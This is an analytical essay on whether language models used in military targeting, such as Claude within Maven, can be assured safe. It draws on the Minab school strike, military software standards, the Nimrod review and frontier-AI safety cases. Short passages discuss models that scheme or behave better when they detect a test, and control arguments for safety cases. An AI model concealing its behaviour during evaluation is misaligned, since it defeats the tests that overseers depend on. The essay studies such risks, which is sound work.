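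Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet might have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. An army could test this on its old target lists by counting the schools the software finds, the schools it misses and the false alarms. A false alarm would usually lead only to an extra review, so this use of a model would be easier to justify than target nomination, as long as officers did not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site was military.

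### What Congress knows

Associated Press (2026) quotes a US official who says the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general outside Central Command. The television station KEYT reports that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

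Congress also lacks basic information about the software. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* describes senior members who could not explain its role in the Iran campaign. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still listing what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and protections for civilians.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the House, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission listed five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch,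 two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier. The experts warned about automation bias and oversight, but the hearing was unlikely to produce operational data for testing their warnings.

The technology is moving towards target nomination. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on software for proposing targets. In an agentic tool, a model plans and carries out a series of steps with little or no instruction between them. If such a tool searches for information, interprets it and proposes a target, an error in an early step can affect all the later ones. A good record for a model that only summarises documents would be weak evidence of how often this happens.

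### The proven-in-use argument

Safety engineers sometimes accept a component because it has already worked well for a long time. IEC 61508 calls such a component "proven in use". The arithmetic is the same as for testing, with past uses in place of test cases. The argument appeals to anyone who has to assess a language model, because it needs no explanation of how the model works. But it holds only under four conditions:

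- The assessor knows how many times people have used the component.
- Someone reliably detects its failures.
- The component has not changed.
- The new environment resembles the old one.

The White House reported that the Iran campaign struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If the strikes were independent and all correct, they would rule out a rate of wrongful strikes above about one in 4,300. That rate would describe the databases, software and human approvers together. Supporting the running example's limit of one in 100,000 would take about 23 campaigns of this size without a wrongful strike.

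Strikes are also the wrong thing to count when assessing the model alone, because an assessor would need a count of every nomination it made, including those that officers rejected, or every summary it wrote. Stanley's statement puts the number of Maven users at more than 50,000 but includes neither count. A model that contributed to 13,000 strikes may have produced a few thousand summaries or a million.

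Detecting failures is harder still. The deaths of so many children at a named school attracted reporters and satellite analysts within days, but nobody may investigate a strike that kills one misidentified man in a house, and the force may record him as a fighter. If investigators recognise only one wrongful strike in ten, even 13,000 strikes with no known failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 430.

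Automation could make this worse. According to Klare, Maven and Claude can together review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. If a model mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, and a model then reads a report that the strike destroyed "the launcher", the record will show a success. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

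The system also changes quickly. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, although CSIS notes that it is unclear which of these models, if any, will run in Maven. Even a perfect record for Claude would provide little evidence about its replacement. Stanley reports that even during the campaign, staff added new sources of intercepted signals and met requests for commercial data in less than a day.

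The environment changed too. The first strikes drew on lists of fixed sites that the military had compiled over years. According to O'Connor, by July the commander of US forces in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Later targets are likely to be newer, mobile or better hidden, and Iran has had months to learn what US sensors detect. A low error rate against old air bases would not justify using the same software to find a launcher in a city.

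Secrecy makes this evidence harder to check, but an assessor with the right clearance could examine classified records and publish only a conclusion. Better record-keeping would solve the problem of counting uses and part of the problem of detecting failures, but the model and the enemy could still change. At best, a service record could support continued use of one version against similar targets for a short time, which is much less than "proven in use" usually means.

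### Records that an assessor could use

A usable log would have to cover every output, not just those that led to a strike. Each entry would need the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received, its answer, the approver's decision and how long that decision took. Investigators could then establish whether a language model had any part in a strike like the one at Minab. CSIS notes that Maven lets people validate the labels AI gives to objects, so the software may already store some of their corrections. Those corrections would cover only the errors that people caught, and an assessor also needs to find the ones they missed.

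People outside the unit could investigate a random sample of strikes, including strikes nobody has complained about. To rule out a wrongful-strike rate above one in 1,000, they would have to confirm the target of every strike in a sample nearly a quarter the size of the Iran campaign. Investigators often cannot reach sites in enemy territory, so they would have to count unresolved strikes separately instead of recording them as correct.

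Public repositories of AI incidents cover the Minab strike. The AI Incident Database has an entry on its *Palantir* page that relies on press reports and describes the AI's role cautiously. The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries on the strike, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) and *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026). Both have AI-generated summaries that link Maven to the attack more firmly than the evidence allows. A count of incidents based on these entries would include the strike more than once.

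Such repositories can supply defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in an assurance case. For example, a developer who reads about Minab can ask whether its own model, approver and no-strike list all depend on one old database. One well-investigated failure is enough to raise that doubt, even if thousands of other strikes remain unexamined. The repositories cannot supply an error rate, because nobody knows how many uses they cover or how many failures they miss.

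No armed force is publicly known to combine complete logs, random outside assessment and an incident repository that independent assessors can use. The United States has some of these parts. Maven brings much of the targeting process into one system, which should make logging easier. The Pentagon also appointed someone outside Central Command to investigate Minab, but Central Command, whose forces carried out the strike, has held the report since April, so outside assessors cannot use it.

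## What standards, regulators and past military safety cases accept as evidence

A service record as patchy as Maven's would not stop ordinary software from getting approval. As in IEC 61508, aircraft and weapons certifiers judge software mainly by records of how a team specified, wrote and tested it.

### Grading the work

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. For hardware, the standard rates a risk by the severity of an accident and its probability. For software, it replaces probability with the amount of control the software has, because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. Severity and control together determine an index, which sets how much work the developers must do.

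The table covers failures that could kill someone. The standard has no entry for language models, so the second column is an interpretation.

| Control the software has | Use that might fit | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anything else to detect an error and step in | Directing a weapon without approval | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
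| Acts, or calls for immediate human action, with time for an independent safeguard to step in | Directing a weapon inside independent limits; nominating targets to one hurried approver | 1 | The same |
| Issues commands or critical information, with several independent safeguards | Nominating targets with several separate checks | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
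| Informs a decision, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Summarising background intelligence | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |

The lighter treatment in the third row applies to a nominating model only if its safeguards are independent. An approver and a second model that both read the same summary would not be independent safeguards.

The standard does not forbid a system whose developers skip some of this work, but an official must accept the resulting risk. The analyst records the software's contribution to that risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2 and medium for index 3. Only the top acquisition official of the armed service can accept a high risk. This process documents the missing evidence and who accepted the risk, but it does not make the weapon safer.

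Civil aviation uses a similar method. Regulators tolerate a failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is extremely improbable, around one in a billion flight hours. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst result of a failure, rather than a share of that failure rate. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer has to check 30 of them. The standard states that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate.

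Most of the objectives concern a chain from requirement to test. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers turn this into a detailed rule with two conditions, one for height and one for the wheels. A programmer writes a few lines of code for the rule, and a reviewer checks that every line traces back to a requirement. Testers then have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough:

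1. Low with the wheels up, where the warning sounds.
2. High with the wheels up, where it does not.
3. Low with the wheels down, where it does not.

If some code never runs in any test, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement.

### Why a purchased language model has no such record

The program that runs a language model is short, and a single prompt exercises most of its lines. A tester could therefore report almost complete code coverage without learning anything about how the model treats a mistranslated intercept. The model's behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers, none of which traces to a requirement.

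The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) acknowledges that machine learning often breaks the chain of requirements at the detailed level, which makes it hard to show that the software meets the requirements above. The developer must instead demonstrate that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. For a vehicle classifier, an assessor can ask which vehicles appear in the training images, in what weather, and who labelled the images.

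If a supplier does not disclose a language model's training data, nobody else can check whether the text covered the dialect an army's analysts care about, or whether an enemy planted documents in it. JSP 936 requires a documented origin for all training and test data, partly to catch this kind of sabotage. CETaS (2024), a British research centre on security and technology, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of buying AI for national security.

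AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. A military force that buys a finished model can produce evidence for four of these, but it has almost none for data management or model learning unless the supplier shares its records.

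A supplier could open its training data to an assessor with the right clearance. That would settle many questions about the data, but it would not supply the missing detailed requirements, because nobody wrote any. The assessor would know more about what went into the model but would still have no rule explaining why the model classified a particular lorry as a missile launcher.

A buyer might reply, with some justification, that extensive testing measures reliability directly, while good process is only a proxy for it. But reviewers of ordinary code can also reason about inputs that no tester tried, which they cannot do with a language model's weights. *White paper* (2026), a paper on moving civilian research into defence, adds that field conditions can differ from those in trials, which can undermine an argument based on testing alone.

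### Functional safety and nuclear power

IEC 61508, the source of the safety integrity levels (SILs), contains little about AI. The checklists in its 2010 edition advise against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above, and make no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This advice dates from when AI mostly meant hand-written rules, and it does not strictly cover a model that proposes targets.

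ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, goes further. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can use existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that give the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** nobody has identified such methods.

A model that copies coordinates from a form into a database might reach Class II, because a program can check the database entry against the form, but a model that decides who is a combatant is probably in Class III.

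The report also distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that is outside the function but can still affect it, for instance by changing how often it has to act. A model that nominates targets is usually outside the safety function, as it is under IEC 61508.

TR 5469 is informative and imposes no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply them. Even with a finished specification, the developer of a Class III system would still have to find the missing methods.

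In a common position on licensing safety-critical software, nuclear regulators from several countries treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This figure applies to software in general, including programs with complete development records. In the running example of 100,000 nominations, a model that reached this limit would make ten errors, while the responsible official accepts one.

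### JSP 936

JSP 936 applies to most AI that the British armed forces build or buy, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that help to plan operations. It is unusually direct about language models, warning that plausible but incorrect output may mislead operators into poor decisions. It sets no scale of dependability, but requires the people who own a risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The confidence that the evidence gives must match how much users rely on the system.

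Several of its compulsory requirements bear on the three uses:

- The developer must test across the intended conditions of use, including realistic extreme cases, and demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside those conditions.
- After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new.
- People must monitor the system's performance and its environment while it is in use.
- If the remaining doubts present too much risk, the force must not adopt AI for that purpose.

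The last rule matters most because it allows an assessor to conclude that no acceptable case exists. JSP 936 gives no example of an application that would fail, and its introduction states the expectation that most concepts can be delivered safely.

JSP 936 is looser where AI advises an operator. It says the project "should" identify alternative sources of information, and it uses "should" for good practice, not obligation. Human approval of a target nomination is a meaningful check only if the operator has independent sources, so an assurance case would have to treat this recommendation as compulsory.

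JSP 936 also permits an argument that the AI carries no more risk than the technology or human decision it replaces, with route planning as its example. The argument suits route planning better than target nomination, because replacing a human planner with AI leaves the number of routes about the same, while a model that nominates targets may greatly increase the number of targets.

The Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A project that cannot comply must assess and manage the extra risk. This is reasonable for a new field, but compliance may then amount to a record of what the project lacks.

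In a 2026 study, Cockburn and Farrow reviewed JSP 936's requirements to assess how workable the directive is. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary, they found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, human interaction with AI, and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because the study is a close reading of the text, it shows where projects are likely to struggle but not how many have.

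The Ministry of Defence has some of the organisation in place. Every part of the ministry has named a senior officer for responsible AI, according to its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to present their evidence.

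In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the minister Luke Pollard confirmed that AI bought by the Ministry of Defence must give the same assurance as AI developed in-house. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the duties to monitor a system and assure it again after changes have not yet been written into contracts as concrete terms. A supplier may have no reason to report changes unless its contract requires it.

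### The British aviation notice

The Military Aviation Authority's October 2025 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, warns that AI may create safety risks that are difficult to quantify, and that the authority cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without mitigation in the system's architecture. Any numerical estimate of such a risk has to include its uncertainty.

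For early uses of machine learning in aircraft, the authority recommends training a model on a large, high-quality dataset and then freezing it so that it does not keep learning in service. The model should operate only within defined conditions, and safety monitors built by traditional methods can limit what the whole system does. Where doubts remain, the project may need manual overrides, kill switches or limits on how people use the aircraft.

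The notice also rejects testing as a substitute for disciplined development. Testing an AI system in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible, as it is for complex conventional software. Developers should therefore acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously and mitigate the effects. After approval, they must keep looking for evidence *against* the system's safety, a requirement that few other rules on military AI state so plainly.

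All of this concerns air safety. The notice covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features, so it would cover software that flies a drone into a village. For drones without a full certificate, the amount of scrutiny depends partly on the risk the aircraft poses to people's lives. Only the notice's method is useful for assessing software that selects the wrong house as a target while the drone itself flies correctly.

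The method does not transfer easily, because a monitor for target selection would have to identify civilians. An army could more easily copy the practice of keeping the model fixed and using it only within defined conditions, and could do so for all three uses.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The American directive covers weapons, so it directly addresses wrongful engagements. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover much of the software in a lethal decision chain.

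| Use | Do the directive's testing duties apply? | Do senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Not unless the model is part of a weapon system | No |
| Nominating targets for approval | Only if the model is part of a weapon system | No, if an operator selects each target |
| Directing a weapon without approval of each attack | Yes | Yes, with exceptions such as some defences against incoming attacks |

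The directive's tests could therefore apply to a nominating model inside a missile launcher but not to the same model in a command centre, where its errors would be no less dangerous and it would probably produce more nominations.

When the directive applies, the Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy that adapts, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After fielding, testers must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features, and the service must watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests. For weapons that need senior review, three top officials must approve development and three must approve fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, although the deputy secretary can waive the review process when there is an urgent military need.

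The directive requires a senior official to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the *non-AI* elements of a weapon. For the AI elements, the matching duty is to turn the department's ethical principles into testable requirements. The same official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

The directive also requires tests of whether developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, while the British aviation notice favors a model that stays fixed. A force can satisfy both by freezing the model between updates, but each rapid update invalidates some of the test evidence when commanders are in a hurry.

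President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon has apparently not published a revision, since its directives website still carries the January 2023 text. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions, whose meaning people still dispute. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that it was meant to adapt to new technology and that the military would continue to put reliability first.

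A defence official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require an operator in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention. An assurance case that included human approval as a safeguard because of the official's statement would depend on something the policy does not guarantee.

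### The bills in Congress and the capacity to test

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. Systems would need ways for a person to intervene, mechanisms that return control to people after a failure, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

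The records and the repository would supply some of the evidence that the Iran campaign lacks. Near misses are especially useful because they include wrong nominations that somebody stopped. The requirement for target-selection "logic" is harder to meet with a language model, because any reasons it outputs for a nomination are also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the nomination.

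The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, H.R. 8800, on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has a tracker for House floor amendments to that bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cites the Senate version separately, as S. 4784. The watchdog group POGO calls the legislation almost done, but both chambers have to pass the same text, and the Senate committee's provisions could change or disappear before then.

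The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work against an adaptive enemy, but the office faces cuts. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

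The office mostly sets standards, approves plans and evaluates results, while the services run many of the tests. Even so, an office of this size could examine only a few systems closely if suppliers replace their models several times a year and each new version needs thousands of test cases with known answers.

### A targeting AI on paper

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined what guidance existing rules give a team that wants to buy such a system. They took a hypothetical program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and traced it through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software acquisition process. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

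They rated the guidance on five concerns. "Explicit" means the guidance gives direct instructions, and "partial" means it is relevant but too vague to follow consistently.

| Concern | Rating | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that a team may overlook |
| Data and rights to it | Partial | Records of origin, quality of labels, versions of datasets |
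| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link a fielded version to its data, weights and settings |
| Management after fielding | Partial | How much decline in performance should trigger retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | Review points and criteria for decisions |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests the gaps come from AI rather than from vague rules. The gap in traceability is the most serious for an assurance case. After a wrong recommendation, the team might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software attack, poisoned data, a compromised model or a faulty component from another supplier. If so, it could not show that a repair had removed the cause.

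An "explicit" rating for testing means only that the guidance tells a team how to plan the tests, not that the targeting AI would pass them or that they could bound a rare error. One analyst assigned all the ratings, so another might have assigned some differently. Lugo and Davis also warn that their results may apply less to general-purpose AI that the Pentagon obtains through commercial licences. The Pentagon gets many language models this way, and a licence may give it even less access to data and weights than the program in the scenario would have.

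One recommendation is to add an AI branch to the existing process, with clearer requirements for each document. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes something closer to a British safety case for the Pentagon. A team would state explicit claims, support them with evidence such as the origin of training data and the results of security tests, and maintain the argument while the system is in use. This would give the scattered documents one structure, but the supplier would still have to provide the evidence.

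### What the Anthropic dispute shows about suppliers

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

A supplier's warning about its own product deserves more weight than its advertising, because the supplier may lose sales by giving it. In an assurance case, Anthropic's warning is a strong defeater for the claim that Claude can direct a weapon. However, the warning contains no error rate and does not establish that the model is reliable enough for the military uses Anthropic accepted. A company may permit a use because it expects people to check the output, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh the errors.

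The dispute also raised the question of who controls the model. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

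The government was worried about deliberate interference, but a well-meant update poses the same problem for an assessor, because the model in use may no longer be the one that passed the tests. A force can reduce this risk by holding its own copy of the weights, recording a digital fingerprint of the file, and refusing any change until testers have accepted it. Testers can use the fingerprint to check that the file is unchanged, but not whether the model was good to begin with. The force also has to control the other parts of the tested version, such as the prompt and the filters.

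### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before, that was meant to find such dangers.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer appointed by the government to investigate, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. At the handover, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team then judged the remaining risks on an inadequate basis, and QinetiQ, the independent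 adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking the reports.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm that belief, and nobody involved seriously expected it to show that the aircraft was unsafe. The long service record made the belief plausible, but it could not reveal a hazard that arose only when a leak and a hot surface coincided.

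The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and making them shorter and easier for operators to use. The review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which helps explain why the authority, in its notice on AI, asks developers to keep looking for evidence against their own systems.

Any assurance case for the language models in Maven would start in a similar position. Tens of thousands of people already use the system, and the Pentagon wants to expand it. An author who concluded that the models were not acceptably safe would be asking commanders to give up a tool in the middle of a war. The author would be under considerable pressure to classify doubts as tolerable, and could easily use a language model to produce hundreds of pages of fluent argument in support.

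Under the rule against open doubts in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the claim that the Nimrod was safe would have failed on the day BAE handed over its reports, without anyone having to predict the fire. For a model already in service, the safety case's author and the responsible official could also agree, before the analysis begins, which findings would require the force to withdraw it. The independent reviewer would need access to the underlying test results and the power to delay approval, both of which are much easier to grant before a force depends on the model.

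## An assurance case attempted for three uses

No armed force is publicly known to have written an assurance case for a generative model in targeting. Anyone attempting one could draw on the argument patterns engineers have developed for other kinds of machine learning, mostly in cars and hospitals, and on the safety cases AI companies have begun to write for their own models.

### Patterns from safety engineering

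AMLAS, the method from the University of York, covers a single machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, including the acceptable risk, and translates them into requirements that testers can check. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it. For the image model, this means that the box it draws around each pedestrian must be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

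The guidance concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, usually to classify things. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, and notes that the full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The same process could work for a vehicle classifier. For a model that writes summaries, it would stall at the translation step, because nobody has found an equivalent of the bounding box for the requirement "does not mislead the analyst".

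*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts AMLAS inside a larger structure that is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). It starts with an ethical argument, supports it with an argument about the whole system, and supports that with arguments about each model. In one of its examples, a program for choosing sepsis drug doses recommended sudden, dangerous changes of dose in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians. The developers traced this hazard to the training method, changed that method, and cut the figure to 8 per cent. An army that buys a finished language model could find a similar hazard but would usually have to ask the supplier to remove it.

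The ethical argument is difficult for any targeting system. It requires developers to rule out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as bearing risk without benefit. People who live near a target bear the risk of a wrong nomination, while most of the benefit goes to the attacking force. Anyone defending the system would have to argue that these people are safer than if analysts chose targets unaided, which requires a measured human error rate.

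Other patterns divide a numerical limit among the parts of a system. *The missing link* (2021), a template for automated driving, splits a limit on crashes into limits on how often the car misperceives something and how often it is in a situation where that mistake is dangerous. The same division would help in targeting, since a misidentified lorry is in danger only if a weapon can reach it.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, would have the developer show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, then limit the consequences of the model's failures as far as practicable, before making any argument about error rates. They put the error rate of models on common classification tasks between one in 10 and one in 1,000. The limit for the model in the running example is one in 1,000, the best rate in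 that range.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and their developers want to know whether such a model could cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that it would not:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the measures around the model prevent it from causing one.
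- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do great harm but behaves as people want.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) predicts that early cases will rely on inability, because the other three arguments lack well-established methods. But inability is the wrong argument for targeting, because an army wants a model for what it can do. Evidence that a model cannot help build a biological weapon does not show that it can tell a tank from a tractor. A control argument is more useful because it concerns the protections around the model. A deference argument relies on the judgment of a second model, which tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

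Khlaaf and Myers West object that developers have changed what "safety case" means. In their account, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, analysts derive a threshold from that decision, and a safety case then shows that a system meets the threshold in a particular use. They argue that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using safety cases to set targets. Other companies refer to a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or saying how probable it may be. Khlaaf and Myers West also think defence officials may wrongly take the term "safety case" as a sign that a system meets established military standards.

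An outside review of one such case supports part of this criticism. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the six reviewers report that the case did not define severe harm, so they had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths in one incident. The case also left unclear whether "the model" included its tools and memory, and which employees would use it. The reviewers added that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without scheming. A model that names the wrong building is unreliable in this way.

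One reply is that some behaviours are dangerous in every use. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that hides its behaviour during tests. They would have developers rule out such behaviour in the model itself, and assess safety once somebody has defined the use. The developers' evidence would then have a modest role in a targeting case. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results do not predict its error rate in war. A developer's study of that behaviour could help show whether the model has this problem.

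Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, rebuild assurance cases for frontier models on ordinary safety practice. Developers would identify hazards, remove or reduce them, name the person who accepts the remaining risk, and collect evidence from the first design decisions until the model's retirement. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. Their worked example covers a model that deceives its developers and one that helps make weapons of mass destruction. This approach improves the method, but the example's top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", still specifies neither a use nor a numerical threshold.

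*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a defined use because it tries out its templates on a government system that evaluates tenders. It also provides patterns for the lack of agreed right answers and for updates outside the owner's control, two problems that would affect any targeting model.

Khlaaf and Myers West's objection is a good reason not to accept a developer's general safety case as evidence for a targeting use. It does not rule out a case written specifically for that use, and they say that an assessment must address a specific application. However, the buyer would have to write most of that case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build a case for a fictional robot maker that uses an AI coding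 agent. They concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which customers could incorporate into their own cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

### The claim tree

The tree below uses the running example of 1,000 nominations a day for 100 days. Its top claim holds only if all six numbered claims hold.

- **Top claim: in this operation, the model's errors cause no more than one wrongful engagement in 100 days.**
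  - **1. Analysts have identified the hazards.**
    - *Evidence required:* an analysis that follows each type of wrong output to a possible strike, with a review by people outside the project.
    - *Strongest defeater:* the model can make kinds of error that nobody listed.
    - *Does it exist?* The methods do, but there is no public analysis of this kind for a targeting model.
  - **2. The force has bounded the use.**
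    - *Evidence required:* written limits on tasks, places, target types and languages, and controls that enforce them.
    - *Strongest defeater:* people use the output for a purpose the limits did not cover, or the war changes.
    - *Does it exist?* Yes for area and time, but not for what people do with a text after they receive it.
  - **3. Testers have bounded the model's error rate at one in 1,000.**
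    - *Evidence required:* about 3,000 error-free test cases from the operation, with reliable answers.
    - *Strongest defeater:* the test cases differ from what the model meets in the war.
    - *Does it exist?* No. The best result on a related task is 20 errors in 1,000.
  - **4. The protections stop 99 errors in 100 and do not fail together.**
    - *Evidence required:* the share of seeded errors that approvers catch, the share of errors that fixed rules cover, and the overlap between the two.
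    - *Strongest defeater:* one wrong record misleads the model, the approver and the no-strike list.
    - *Does it exist?* Partly. Engineers can prove that a simple rule works as written, but there is no public miss rate for people who approve a model's nominations.
  - **5. The force controls changes.**
    - *Evidence required:* a frozen model, a record of its settings, and a rule that no new version enters use without tests.
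    - *Strongest defeater:* the supplier or a commander in a hurry changes the model before the tests are complete.
    - *Does it exist?* The technical means do, but contracts often lack the necessary terms.
  - **6. Monitoring would reveal a breach.**
    - *Evidence required:* complete logs, and outside investigation of a random sample of strikes.
    - *Strongest defeater:* the force records people it killed by mistake as fighters.
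    - *Does it exist?* No armed force is publicly known to have both.

Claims 3 and 4 together meet the limit of one wrongful engagement, but only if claim 2 also holds. Kläs and colleagues extend their formula for untested conditions to include the effect of protections:

rate of harmful errors ≤ p(1 − q − d) + q

Here p is the error rate from testing, d is the share of errors that the protections detect, and q is the share of cases outside the tested conditions, all of which count as failures. In the running example, errors within the tested conditions use up the whole allowance of one in 100,000. If one of the 100,000 nominations comes from outside those conditions, the limit the author can defend rises from one wrongful strike to two.

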